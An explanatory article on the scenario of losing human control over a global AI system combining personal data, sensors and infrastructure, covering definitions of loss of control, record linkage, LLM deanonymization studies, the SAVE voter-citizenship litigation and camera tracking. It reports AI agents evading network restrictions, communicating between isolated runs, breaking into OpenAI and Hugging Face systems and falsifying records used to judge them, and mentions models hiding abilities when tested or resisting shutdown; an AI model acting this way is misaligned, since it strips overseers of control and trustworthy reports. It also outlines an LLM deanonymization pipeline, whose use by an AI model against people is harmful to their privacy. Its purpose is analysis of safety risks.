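# Loss of human control over a global AI system that combines private data, sensor feeds and infrastructure access

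## What the scenario is and what loss of control means

Loss of human control over a global AI system is a threat scenario in AI safety and AI governance. In its most far-reaching form, one AI system, or several so closely linked that they act as one, combines private data about a large part of the world's people, reads live signals from cameras and other sensors, and can operate infrastructure such as power, payments and transport. People can no longer reliably check it, correct it or switch it off. No publicly known system fits the whole description. Most of the parts exist, but different companies and governments control them separately, and some work much better than others.

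Such a system would use familiar kinds of data. Personal records supply facts that seldom change: names, addresses, family ties, medical and court files. Bank and card data show what people buy and whom they pay. Phones, cars, electricity meters and other connected devices report where people are, often minute by minute, and camera feeds add faces and number plates, including those of people who carry no device. The system would turn these data into profiles (this woman lives here, earns this much, sees these friends) and predictions (she will probably miss a loan payment, or go to Saturday's march). Once somebody connected it to payment systems and physical infrastructure, it would also act, for example by blocking a payment, opening a gate or cutting the power to a street.

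The system accumulates knowledge, access and authority over time, in different ways. Knowledge grows as long as the sensors run. Access, meaning the channels through which the system can reach other machines, grows whenever an engineer adds a connection. Authority, meaning what people let the system settle without asking them, can grow without anyone deciding that it should, as when a clerk who has approved the last thousand recommendations stops reading them. Arthur Sidney of The Sidney Group calls this kind of gradual transfer "authority drift" in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026). Sidney argues that control requires more than the presence of a human "in the loop". Some responsible person or body must receive the relevant information, have authority over the function, have the technical means to step in, and keep all of these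 as systems and suppliers change. The imagined system accumulates much the same things, so people could gradually lose them as it gains them.

### Where the fear comes from

In 1965 a committee of economists under Richard Ruggles of Yale proposed that the US government pool its agencies' statistical files in one federal data centre, and a task force under the economist Carl Kaysen backed the idea the next year. Researchers wanted the National Data Center, as it became known, only so that they could use tax, census and social security figures without applying to each agency in turn. Members of Congress feared it would create a dossier on every citizen. Representative Cornelius Gallagher held hearings in the summer of 1966, and the government dropped the plan within a few years. At the hearings, the RAND engineer Paul Baran testified that separate computers would threaten privacy just as a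 central archive would, if someone connected them.

Total Information Awareness was more ambitious, because its planners wanted to find individuals. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up an office for it in January 2002 under John Poindexter, a former national security adviser. Analysts were to search government and commercial records for patterns that resembled preparing a terrorist attack, and a companion project worked on recognising people at a distance by face and gait. Congress restricted the programme early in 2003, and the Pentagon renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness that May. Congress closed the office in September, though some of the research continued at other agencies.

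Critics of both schemes feared officials with a very large archive and hardly discussed a computer that acted on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, traces the worry about such a computer to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later supplied a term for the extreme case. His 2006 essay *What is a Singleton?* defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom did not regard a singleton as bad in itself, because it might, for example, end arms races, but if a bad one formed, nobody would be left outside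 it who could step in.

### Whether control can come back

Definitions of loss of control broadly agree that people lose the ability to direct the system and stop it, but differ on whether they may be able to regain it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) uses the term only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition's wording, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), was "no clear path to regaining control". The newer definition is slightly broader because it includes cases where a clear path exists but is extremely costly.

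The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that grew out of a scientific meeting in 2025, also originally used the phrase "no clear path" in its definition, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who surveyed the definitions for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Much of the 2026 edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), covers what comes before loss of control. Its contributors treat behaviour that undermines control as an early warning. Their leading example is a model that can tell when it is being tested and may then hide what it can do. They ask researchers to define clear red lines for such abilities.

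The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sets a lower threshold for loss of control, which doesn't depend on whether people can regain it. Its September brief on a single incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, counts control as lost once people are unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously, according to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues read the code as leaving open whether the loss is reversible.

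Whether the incident behind the brief counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools) got around network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The activity could be stopped, so it does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes it as a warning about one possible route to loss of control, and declines to estimate how probable a severe case is. The Hindustan Times reported that in November 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said "significant loss of control events" were already happening and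 gave this incident as his example. The same article cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. Probably none of those roughly 340 incidents would meet the Report's stricter definition.

Definitions of loss of control differ in other ways that matter for a system built on private data. Some writers use the term only for machines more intelligent than people, while Russell's definition, in Stix and colleagues' survey, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is broader still and includes a system that merely operates beyond its intended scope. In cybersecurity, the phrase can refer to unauthorised access to personal information, so a leak from a medical database can count as loss of control even if no AI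 is involved.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In an active case, the AI system works against human control, while in a passive case, people stop exercising control because they have come to rely on the system. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to active cases and discuss over-reliance elsewhere in the International AI Safety Report. That division doesn't suit this scenario well. A system that had gained authority because nobody checked its recommendations any more would be just as hard to remove, and no one could say exactly when control was lost.

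A workable definition of loss of control for this scenario is therefore a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, limit, stop or reverse what an AI system does. This is close to the UN panel's definition but adds "reverse", because switching off a system of this kind does not undo what it has already done. Copied medical files stay copied, and a hospital that lost power will still have gone without it. Under this definition, loss of control can last an afternoon or forever, and the difference is one of degree.

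### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues propose a scale for loss of control. They collected 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and placed each on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They used the results to define three degrees of loss of control.

Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Suppose officials ask the system to look for fraud in benefit payments, and it starts suspending payments on its own whenever a camera records a claimant at a workplace. Staff notice within days, withdraw its access to the payment system and pay claimants the money they missed.

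Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can still contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In the scenario, the system manages payments and electricity across several countries and keeps issuing commands after its operators withdraw their approval, because linked agencies still run copies of it under their own passwords. Engineers regain control by taking whole networks offline for weeks and rebuilding them by hand. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and Stix and colleagues give human extinction as the example. In this version of the scenario, the system controls power, water and communications everywhere, defeats each attempt to remove it, and lets supplies fail until nobody survives.

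The scale is rough, and its makers warn that none of its boundaries is exact. The line between deviation and bounded loss comes from the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events in a homeland security risk assessment, and the scale uses economic impact as a proxy for both axes. That proxy works poorly for a surveillance system. A government could lose control of a system that watches everyone and quietly restricts the movements of a few thousand people, and the economic damage might be small. The scale also has a gap at the top. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because they find it too uncertain, yet a world in which everyone is alive and nobody can remove the system is close to what people usually fear from this scenario. That outcome is permanent, like strict loss of control, but does not involve human extinction.

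### From city records to traffic signals

How much damage an AI system can do depends partly on the model and partly on where people put it. Stix and colleagues concentrate on where people put it, since researchers do not yet understand well enough how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. They use three terms. The deployment context is the use that people intend for a system together with the environment in which it works. Affordances are the resources and opportunities in that environment through which it can affect the world, such as a network link or an email account. Permissions are the authorisations that people give it to use its abilities through those affordances. (Bengio and colleagues make nearly the same division in the International AI Safety Report, under the names criticality, access and permissions.)

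A city might install an assistant to answer its employees' questions about records such as vehicle registrations, parking fines, building permits and maintenance logs. The assistant's deployment context is an office, its affordances are a search tool and a chat window, and its only permission is to read. If it goes wrong, it gives a false answer or shows a file to someone who should not see it. Either mistake can be serious for the person concerned but seldom for the whole city.

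A year later the traffic department lets the assistant set the signals. The model may be unchanged, in which case a safety test of the model alone would give the same result as before. But the deployment context now includes critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm the public. The assistant has a new affordance, the link to the signal controllers, and a new permission, to change their timing, so its mistakes can now delay an ambulance. Stix and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a system in such a context ask how a failure could cascade from one connected system to the next.

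A system's affordances can exceed its permissions. Suppose the city allows the assistant only to propose new timings, which an engineer then approves, but the link it uses for proposals can also write directly to the controllers. Only the assistant's compliance then prevents it from changing the timings without approval. OpenAI's agents crossed a similar gap in the summer of 2026, when they used an available channel to communicate, without permission, between test runs that were supposed to be separate. Stix and colleagues therefore advise asking first whether a task needs an affordance at all, then listing every action the affordance would make possible, and only then writing the permissions, keeping them to the minimum.

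The assistant also kept its access to the records when it was given control of the traffic signals, so it can look up who owns a car and then turn the lights red in front of it. Neither department approved that combination, though each decision was reasonable at the time. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to produce many decisions like these. They conclude that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have what they need to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it.

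### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Suppose that one morning bank cards and transit passes stop working for ten thousand residents of that city. The failure could have three quite different causes, and the residents cannot tell which one it is.

Officials may have ordered it because the ten thousand had signed a petition. That would be misuse rather than loss of control, because the system did what the people in charge of it wanted. If anything, too few people had too much control. The remedies are courts, elections, a free press and limits on what an office may order, all of which act on people.

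The system may instead have malfunctioned, for example because a faulty update matched the residents with the wrong entries on a list of fraud suspects. Engineers may find it hard to locate the fault, but the system does not resist the repair. A malfunction can also occur when no part is broken. Barrett and colleagues apply to AI a method from safety engineering that treats an accident as a failure of control in a whole system of people and machines. They stress that every AI component may operate exactly as its makers trained it while the combination still produces a hazard. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. In the city, an appropriately cautious fraud detector and a payment system that correctly acts on its output could together shut out thousands of honest people.

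In the remaining case, the system pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Suppose the city asked it to reduce the offences that cameras record, and it found that people who cannot pay or travel commit fewer offences in front of cameras. Researchers call this misalignment, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it arises. The goal that people set may be a poor stand-in for the one they had in mind, as with the cameras. Or a model may learn the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment is harder to fix than an ordinary fault because a capable system may hide what it is doing, or resist a shutdown, to keep going.

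The terminology is not settled. The International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control, including misalignment, as a type of malfunction. Stix and colleagues divide malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunctions", and argue that pure malfunctions would still occur occasionally even if the alignment problem were solved. Misuse and loss of control can also overlap. A person could deliberately build or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, which starts as misuse and becomes loss of control once that person cannot stop the system either.

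The cases are hard to tell apart in practice, even with full access to the logs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* recounts that the company at first understood the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security matter, and only later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* disputes the later reading. It argues that the agents had no goals of their own and cheated in order to do what they had been told, because some 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in the test people had set them were impossible to solve as instructed. On this view, responsibility rests with whoever set the task. The UN panel's press release, by contrast, warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions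 and conceal it.

The two accounts are closer than they look, since both accept that the final goal came from people and that the break-in and the concealment did not. Social Europe has the better starting point for deciding who should pay for the damage, because a tool that overdoes its task still has an owner. The origin of the final goal matters less for control, because the agents tried to falsify the records people would have used to judge them. An operator who relies on those records has the same problem whether the agent is pursuing a goal of its own or only trying to pass the test.

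## How separate records become one profile of a person

A tax office, a hospital and a phone company may each keep a file on the same woman. The tax office lists her as Katherine Byrne, the hospital lists her as Kate Walsh, and the phone company has a number and a list of the masts her phone has used. To combine these files into one profile, an AI system must first identify which records are hers. Statisticians call this record linkage, and they worked out how to do it by computer decades before anyone used AI for it.

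### Linking two files

Suppose a government wants to link a tax file and a health file that each cover one million people and share no identity number. Its programmers first clean both files. They write all dates in the same order, expand "Wm" to "William", split addresses into street, town and postcode, and remove duplicates. Without this cleaning, a birth date with the day and month reversed would look like someone else's.

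They then choose which pairs of records to compare. Comparing every tax record with every health record means a trillion (10¹²) pairs, which would take a computer eleven and a half days at a million comparisons a second. Programmers usually cut the number by comparing only records that share something, such as a year of birth. With people spread evenly over 80 birth years, 12.5 billion pairs remain, and the job takes three and a half hours. But if a woman's birth year is wrong in one file, her two records won't be compared, so programmers often repeat the comparison with a different shared field, such as the postcode.

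For each remaining pair, the program compares the records field by field and turns the result into a score. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistical office, published the standard method in 1969. It needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is a little below 1, because clerks mistype and people marry or move. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the score. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. The score is measured in bits, and each added bit doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same person.

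The figures below are invented but plausible. In practice, statisticians estimate m and u from pairs that clerks have checked by hand, or with an algorithm that works from the files themselves.

| Field | m | u | Bits if it agrees | Bits if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 1 in 1,000 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| First name | 0.90 | 1 in 100 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1 in 30,000 | +14.8 | −5.1 |
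| Sex | 0.99 | 1 in 2 | +1.0 | −5.6 |

Agreement on sex is worth very little, since half of all wrong pairs agree on it too, but disagreement counts heavily against a match.

Each person appears at most once in each file, so at most a million of the trillion possible pairs, or one in a million, can be true matches. The odds against a randomly picked pair being a match are therefore about a million to one. Since a million is roughly 2²⁰, it takes about 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds, and between six and seven more to be 99 per cent sure. Two records that agree only on surname and birth date score 24.7 bits, well past even odds but short of 99 per cent. If they agree on all four fields, they score 32.2 bits, and the odds are about 5,000 to one in favour of a match.

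Two records that agree on surname, birth date and sex but not on first name score 22.4 bits, which still favours a match by more than five to one. Same-sex twins produce this pattern. The formula adds up the scores for each field as if the fields were independent, but they are not independent within a family.

The last step is to decide which pairs of records to link. Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds: the program links pairs above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and a clerk reviews the rest. They proved that, if the probabilities are right, no other rule with the same rates of false links and missed links leaves the clerk fewer pairs. Somebody still has to choose those rates. A hospital may want few false links, because merging two patients' files could lead it to give one of them a drug he is allergic to. A fraud office may tolerate more false links in order to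 miss fewer offenders. A false link can combine one man's income and another man's convictions in a single profile, and either man may suffer the consequences.

### Why a few facts are enough

Singling out one person among the world's 8.2 billion takes about 33 bits of information, because 33 yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining group will reduce it to one. A birth date supplies about 14.9 bits if births are spread evenly over 30,000 dates. Sex supplies one more. Knowing that the person lives in a particular town of 10,000 supplies 19.6, because only one person in 820,000 lives there. The total is 35.5 bits, which is more than enough, on average, to single someone out.

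The town has 10,000 inhabitants and there are 60,000 possible combinations of birth date and sex, so about 85 per cent of the inhabitants share theirs with nobody else in town. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar figure from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who calculated that postcode, birth date and sex could single out 87 per cent of the US population.

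Adding the bits is accurate only if the facts are independent. In a university town, for example, half the inhabitants may be students born within the same four years. Those 5,000 people have fewer than 3,000 possible combinations of birth date and sex, so a typical student shares both with one or two others, while a ninety-year-old there is almost certainly unique. Facts can also overlap, so knowing a woman's employer adds few bits to knowing her home town if most of the town works there.

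To put a name to a unique record, someone needs a second file that lists the same facts beside a name. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas, showed that this second file could be as ordinary as a set of public film reviews. Netflix had published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, with numbers in place of names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov calculated that eight ratings and their approximate dates would single out 99 per cent of the subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks out. Their method gave more weight to obscure films than to popular ones, and made no guess unless the best candidate scored well above the second best. They compared the data with public reviews by about fifty users of the film site IMDb and found two strong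 matches. They could not confirm either match, so the study is much better evidence of how unique people's tastes are than of how often an attack would succeed.

In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues did similar work on movement, using 15 months of records for 1.5 million customers of a European mobile operator. The records showed the nearest antenna and the hour each time a customer used the phone. The researchers drew points at random from one customer's trace and counted how many other traces contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95 per cent of the customers, and two were enough for more than half. Making the times or places ten times coarser reduced the share of customers who could be singled out by only about a fifth. The researchers did not identify anyone by name, but a bank that knows where and when a customer paid by card on four occasions has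 roughly what it would need to find her in such a file.

### What language models changed

A program can directly compare structured data such as ratings, dates and antennas, but much of what people reveal about themselves online is prose, scattered over years of comments about their work, children or dog. A patient investigator could always work out who had written it, but nobody would do that for a million people. Lermen and colleagues, who work at ETH Zurich, the AI company Anthropic and the research programme MATS, tested whether large language models now make this practical on a large scale.

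The researchers first tried an AI agent that could search the web. They collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their profiles on LinkedIn, where people publish their careers under their real names. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and handles, and asked the agent who the person was. It named 226 correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

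A smaller test drew on interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had partly redacted to protect their identities before publishing. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on 33 who had talked about their past research, and it offered names for 11 of them. They judged nine of the names to be right but could not fully verify this.

The web searches made it hard to tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a fixed procedure, whose four stages closely follow those of older record linkage. First, a language model extracts revealing details from each person's posts, much as programmers clean a file. The procedure then finds a shortlist of candidates by converting these details into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. A second model reasons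 over the shortlist and picks the best match or none. Finally, the procedure ranks the matches by confidence, so its user can choose how confident a match must be to accept it.

The researchers measured precision, the share of accepted matches that are correct, and recall, the share of findable people the procedure correctly identifies. They compared the results with those of the Netflix method, adapted to each of three datasets.

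In the first dataset, the researchers looked for the Hacker News accounts of 987 people with LinkedIn profiles, among about 89,000 active accounts. At 90 per cent precision, the procedure found about 55 per cent of the 987 accounts, while the older method found 0.1 per cent. At 99 per cent precision, the procedure still found 45 per cent. Most of those matches came from the reasoning stage, since the embedding search alone found only 4 per cent.

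The second dataset was much harder. It contained 9,781 people who had discussed films on Reddit, a large discussion site, both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller forums. The researchers treated the two sets of posts as if they came from different accounts and let the procedure use only the films mentioned and the opinions about them. Nearly half the people had mentioned just one film in both places. Recall at 90 per cent precision was 8.5 per cent overall, but rose from about 3 per cent for people with one film in common to 48 per cent for those with ten or more.

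For the third dataset, Lermen and colleagues split the Reddit histories of 5,000 people into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and added 5,000 other people to the pool of later parts. The procedure linked a third of the people at 99 per cent precision, while the older method linked almost no one even at 90 per cent. The best result in the whole study was 68 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision, compared with nearly zero for the best method without a language model.

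Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall figures may be too high for real attacks. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page have little reason to hide, and are probably easier to find than people who do. Two halves of one Reddit account are also more alike than a person's public and secret accounts. The models may have seen some of the posts in training, though more reasoning improved the results, which suggests that memorisation was not the whole explanation. The procedure also finds a smaller share of accounts in larger pools. At 90 per cent precision, it found 68 per cent of the LinkedIn users' accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000, and the researchers roughly project 45 per cent among a million.

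They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real attacks better than recall does. Even so, precision also depends on how many of the people sought are in the pool at all. In the main tests, everyone was. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the general case:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1−π)G)

Here π is the share of people who have a true match in the pool. Of these people, T is the share matched correctly (recall) and F is the share matched to the wrong candidate. G is the share of people absent from the pool who are matched to somebody anyway. Suppose T is 50 per cent, F is 3 per cent and G is 2 per cent. If everyone is in the pool, 94 per cent of the matches are right. If only one person in a hundred is, precision falls to 20 per cent, because false matches for the many absent people outnumber the correct matches. An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident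 matches. In the researchers' simulation, a version of the procedure still found about 9 per cent of the people who had a true match, at 90 per cent precision, when only one person in 10,000 had one.

A system that covered a whole population would make many correct links and many wrong ones. If a government tried to link a million people's accounts with 55 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision, it would get 550,000 right and about 61,000 wrong. Lermen and colleagues claim that the models lower the cost of this work, not that they find anything a skilled investigator would miss. They doubt that AI companies can block such use, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

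### Facts that nobody recorded

Linkage combines recorded facts, while inference adds new ones. For example, if a man complains about a tram strike, the rent on a two-room flat and his supervisor's comments on chapter four, a language model can make a good guess at his city, income and age, even though he stated none of them.

Several groups have measured the accuracy of such guesses. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported in 2023 that the best model they tested correctly guessed Reddit users' attributes, such as location, occupation and income, on its first try about 85 per cent of the time. Most of the answers used for scoring came from people who had studied the same posts, so the figure partly measures how often the model agreed with human guesses. A later system called AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four AI agents, reached 85 to 92 per cent, according to Lermen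 and colleagues.

Relying on those averages would be dangerous for a rare trait. Suppose that 2 per cent of people have a certain illness and that a model correctly classifies 90 per cent of those who have it and 90 per cent of those who don't. Among 10,000 people, it will flag 180 who are ill and 980 who are well, so about five out of six people flagged do not have the illness.

Linking records also makes new inferences possible, and those inferences can then be used to link more records. The agent that identified the Hacker News users worked from summaries containing both stated and inferred facts, so a wrong guess about someone's profession could have led it to the wrong person. Once it has linked two accounts, it has more text from which to infer. Anthropic has said that AI can assemble scattered data into a picture of somebody's life, and cameras add faces to the evidence that a system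 can match. A wrong birth date in a hospital file can be traced to the hospital and corrected there, but a wrong guess about an illness has no such source, and the person may never learn that anyone made it.

### The SAVE citizenship database

The United States has recently matched tens of millions of voters against federal records without using a language model. It used Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system Congress created in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of people who applied for benefits. For nearly four decades, SAVE mainly searched the immigration records of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Agencies looked people up one at a time by immigration number. They could not ordinarily use SAVE to confirm the citizenship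 of someone born in the United States, because DHS had no file on that person.

In 2025 DHS connected SAVE to the records of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which cover most Americans, and allowed states to upload their entire voter rolls. A state supplies names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers, which DHS passes to the SSA. The SSA answers true or false on whether the number, name and birth date each match its records, and reports whether those records show that the person is a citizen. If the state had only part of a number and there is a match, DHS receives the full number and keeps it, so its own records grow as states use the system.

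Solicitor General John Sauer described the later stages in the government's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026). If a person's details match Social Security records, but the records do not confirm that the person is a living citizen, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems when an immigration number is available. If these do not settle the question, the case goes to an analyst. After that, the state is told to ask the voter for proof.

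According to government figures from the same application, quoted in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the new SAVE has checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states since May 2025 and flagged 28,635, about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens. Noncitizens on voter rolls are very rare, so even a low error rate can make most flags wrong, as with a test for a rare illness. If one registered voter in 10,000 were a noncitizen and SAVE caught them all, it would have flagged 6,500 people correctly and some 22,000 citizens by mistake. More than three-quarters of the flags would be wrong, even though SAVE had cleared over 99.9 per cent of citizens. Nobody has published a count of how many flags were wrong.

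Citizens who naturalised after receiving a Social Security number are most at risk. The D.C. Circuit describes two such members of the League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group, who swore that the Social Security Administration still listed them as noncitizens. One had tried to update the record without success. The agency does not require people to report a change in citizenship, since their benefits may not depend on it. In Texas, SAVE returned adverse results for League members whose federal records had the same error. State officials made them prove their citizenship and cancelled some of their voter registrations.

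A better matching score would not have helped these voters, because the system could find the right person and still return outdated information about her that had been collected for a different purpose. Both agencies knew of this danger. DHS had warned that gaps in the Social Security data could produce false results, and the Social Security Administration had cautioned that citizenship information adequate for its own programmes might be out of date for other uses.

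Local officials who checked SAVE's results also found them weak. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the recorder used SAVE to identify 60 potential noncitizens among voters whom the state had listed as citizens by mistake. The county attorney determined that eight were noncitizens registered because of that mistake, according to KJZZ's *Maricopa County attorney won’t charge 8 noncitizens who voted after MVD glitch* (2026). Some of the other 52 may also have been noncitizens, but a flag was clearly a poor basis for removing anyone from the voter rolls.

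In October 2026 the administration gave California 20,000 names of likely noncitizens. It is unclear whether SAVE produced them. Staff in Los Angeles County reviewed 200 of the records and found cancelled registrations, people with no voting history and people apparently born in the United States, according to KSAT's *9th Circuit questions DOJ demand to set aside 20,000 California mail ballots* (2026).

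Sauer argues that SAVE's results never identify anyone as a noncitizen, only show that the government cannot confirm citizenship, and that any harm to voters comes from the states. The first claim is true of the message SAVE sends. The D.C. Circuit answered the second well, reasoning that the states' reaction was predictable because they wanted the new SAVE in the expectation of acting on its results. SAVE had no permission to cancel a registration, but its results had much the same effect when officials treated a missing confirmation as evidence of noncitizenship.

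The League and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, sued in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set the new system aside. She held that it violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. She also held that the agencies had haphazardly combined millions of people's private records, including citizenship data they knew was unreliable. Government lawyers had argued that only a small number of naturalised voters were likely to have inaccurate records. Sooknanan called this a "red herring", according to WCBI's *Judge blocks Trump administration’s overhauled database of Americans’ personal information*.

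In July, despite Sooknanan's order, a federal court in Florida held DHS to an earlier settlement and made it restore some of the new features for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio. The D.C. Circuit refused by two votes to one on 4 September to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it by six votes to three on 25 September. CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* reports that the majority thought the challengers' claims "likely lack merit" because immigration law obliges the federal government to answer states that ask about a voter's citizenship. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that burdening even a few lawful voters was worse than making the government wait.

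The effect on the 3 November elections was probably small. Federal law forbids systematic removals from the voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election, and by late September the search for noncitizens had not led to large purges, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). The night before the election, another federal judge in Washington found that DHS and the Justice Department had no authority to distribute lists of purported noncitizens to election officials. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* that the government could still appeal.

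The government has also merged records outside SAVE. A separate "data lake" at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the DHS agency that runs SAVE, holds Social Security numbers together with biometric, tax, employment and medical records, according to Reichmann in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*.

The Supreme Court has not finally decided whether the new SAVE is lawful. Under its ruling in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the suspension lasts until the D.C. Circuit rules on the appeal and the Supreme Court resolves any petition that follows. The suspension was still in force in late November 2026. By then, states could again upload whole voter rolls, and the 90-day ban on systematic removals had ended with the election.

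## How cameras and sensors are joined, from one city to many countries

Records of where a person lives and what they earn may be years old, but cameras and other sensors can show where that person is now. To do this, software must find a person or vehicle in an image, identify it, connect sightings from different cameras, store the results and let people search them. Engineers have built software for all of these steps, but they have tested some far more thoroughly than others.

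### From an image to a name

Suppose Katherine Byrne, whom the tax office and the hospital list under different surnames, walks past a camera outside a station. The software's first step is detection, in which a neural network trained on many labelled images draws a box around every person, face and vehicle in each frame. This works well unless people are far away, badly lit or hidden behind one another.

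The next step is identification. A briefing on police use of facial recognition by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes how this works for faces. Software converts a face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates on file and gives each pair a similarity score. Templates work like text embeddings, so two photographs of the same face should produce similar templates. If the best score exceeds the operator's threshold, the software reports a match.

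Police use face recognition live and after the event. In a live search, they compare each passing face with a watchlist of people they want to find. In a retrospective search, they start with an image from an inquiry, such as a still from a shop's camera, and look for the same face among stored photographs. UK police run more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month against over 19 million custody images, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that London's Metropolitan Police draw their live watchlist of about 17,000 people mainly from custody photographs because CCTV images are not accurate enough.

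Vehicles are easier to identify than people because they display number plates. Software that reads a plate correctly can look up the registered keeper at once, but the plate doesn't identify the driver.

### Following someone from camera to camera

Byrne walks on, and the next camera records only her back. Following her within a single view is fairly simple, because the camera takes perhaps 30 images a second. She barely moves from one image to the next, so software can join the boxes into a track. Between two cameras, she may disappear for several minutes and reappear at a different angle in different light. The software then compares her clothing, build and bag with those of people who recently left other views, and checks whether she could have walked the distance in that time. It links the new track to the most similar old one, or treats her as a new person if no score is high enough.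 This is record linkage with much weaker evidence, because thousands of people own similar dark coats.

The software can record two people as one, or one person as several. Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. One camera records someone entering the pharmacy at 8:14, another records a nurse crossing the lobby at 8:20, and no camera covers the corridor between them. The recordings are genuine, but if the software gives the two people the same identity, a security officer may believe that the nurse has just left the pharmacy, which neither recording shows.

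Researchers grade trackers with scores that combine such errors. One of the most common is IDF1, which *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey of the field, defines as

IDF1 = TP / (TP + ½FN + ½FP)

TP counts the sightings to which the tracker gave the right identity. FN counts real appearances that it missed or attributed to someone else, and FP counts identities that it assigned wrongly. Another score, HOTA, separates finding people from keeping their identities apart. As *Calibration-Free 3D Multi-Camera People Tracking for Indoor Environment* (2026) explains, it is the geometric mean of a detection score and an association score:

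HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

Researchers calculate it at 19 levels of strictness and take the average.

*ReWorld-Track* (September 2026) proposes a new tracker and compares it with other methods on footage of vehicles and pedestrians. One of those methods, Camera-link, scored 57.7 for detection and 70.9 for association, giving a combined score (HOTA) of 63.9. Its score for identifying vehicles and pedestrians consistently (IDF1) was 78.7. If missed and false identities were equally common, about one sighting in five had the wrong identity or none.

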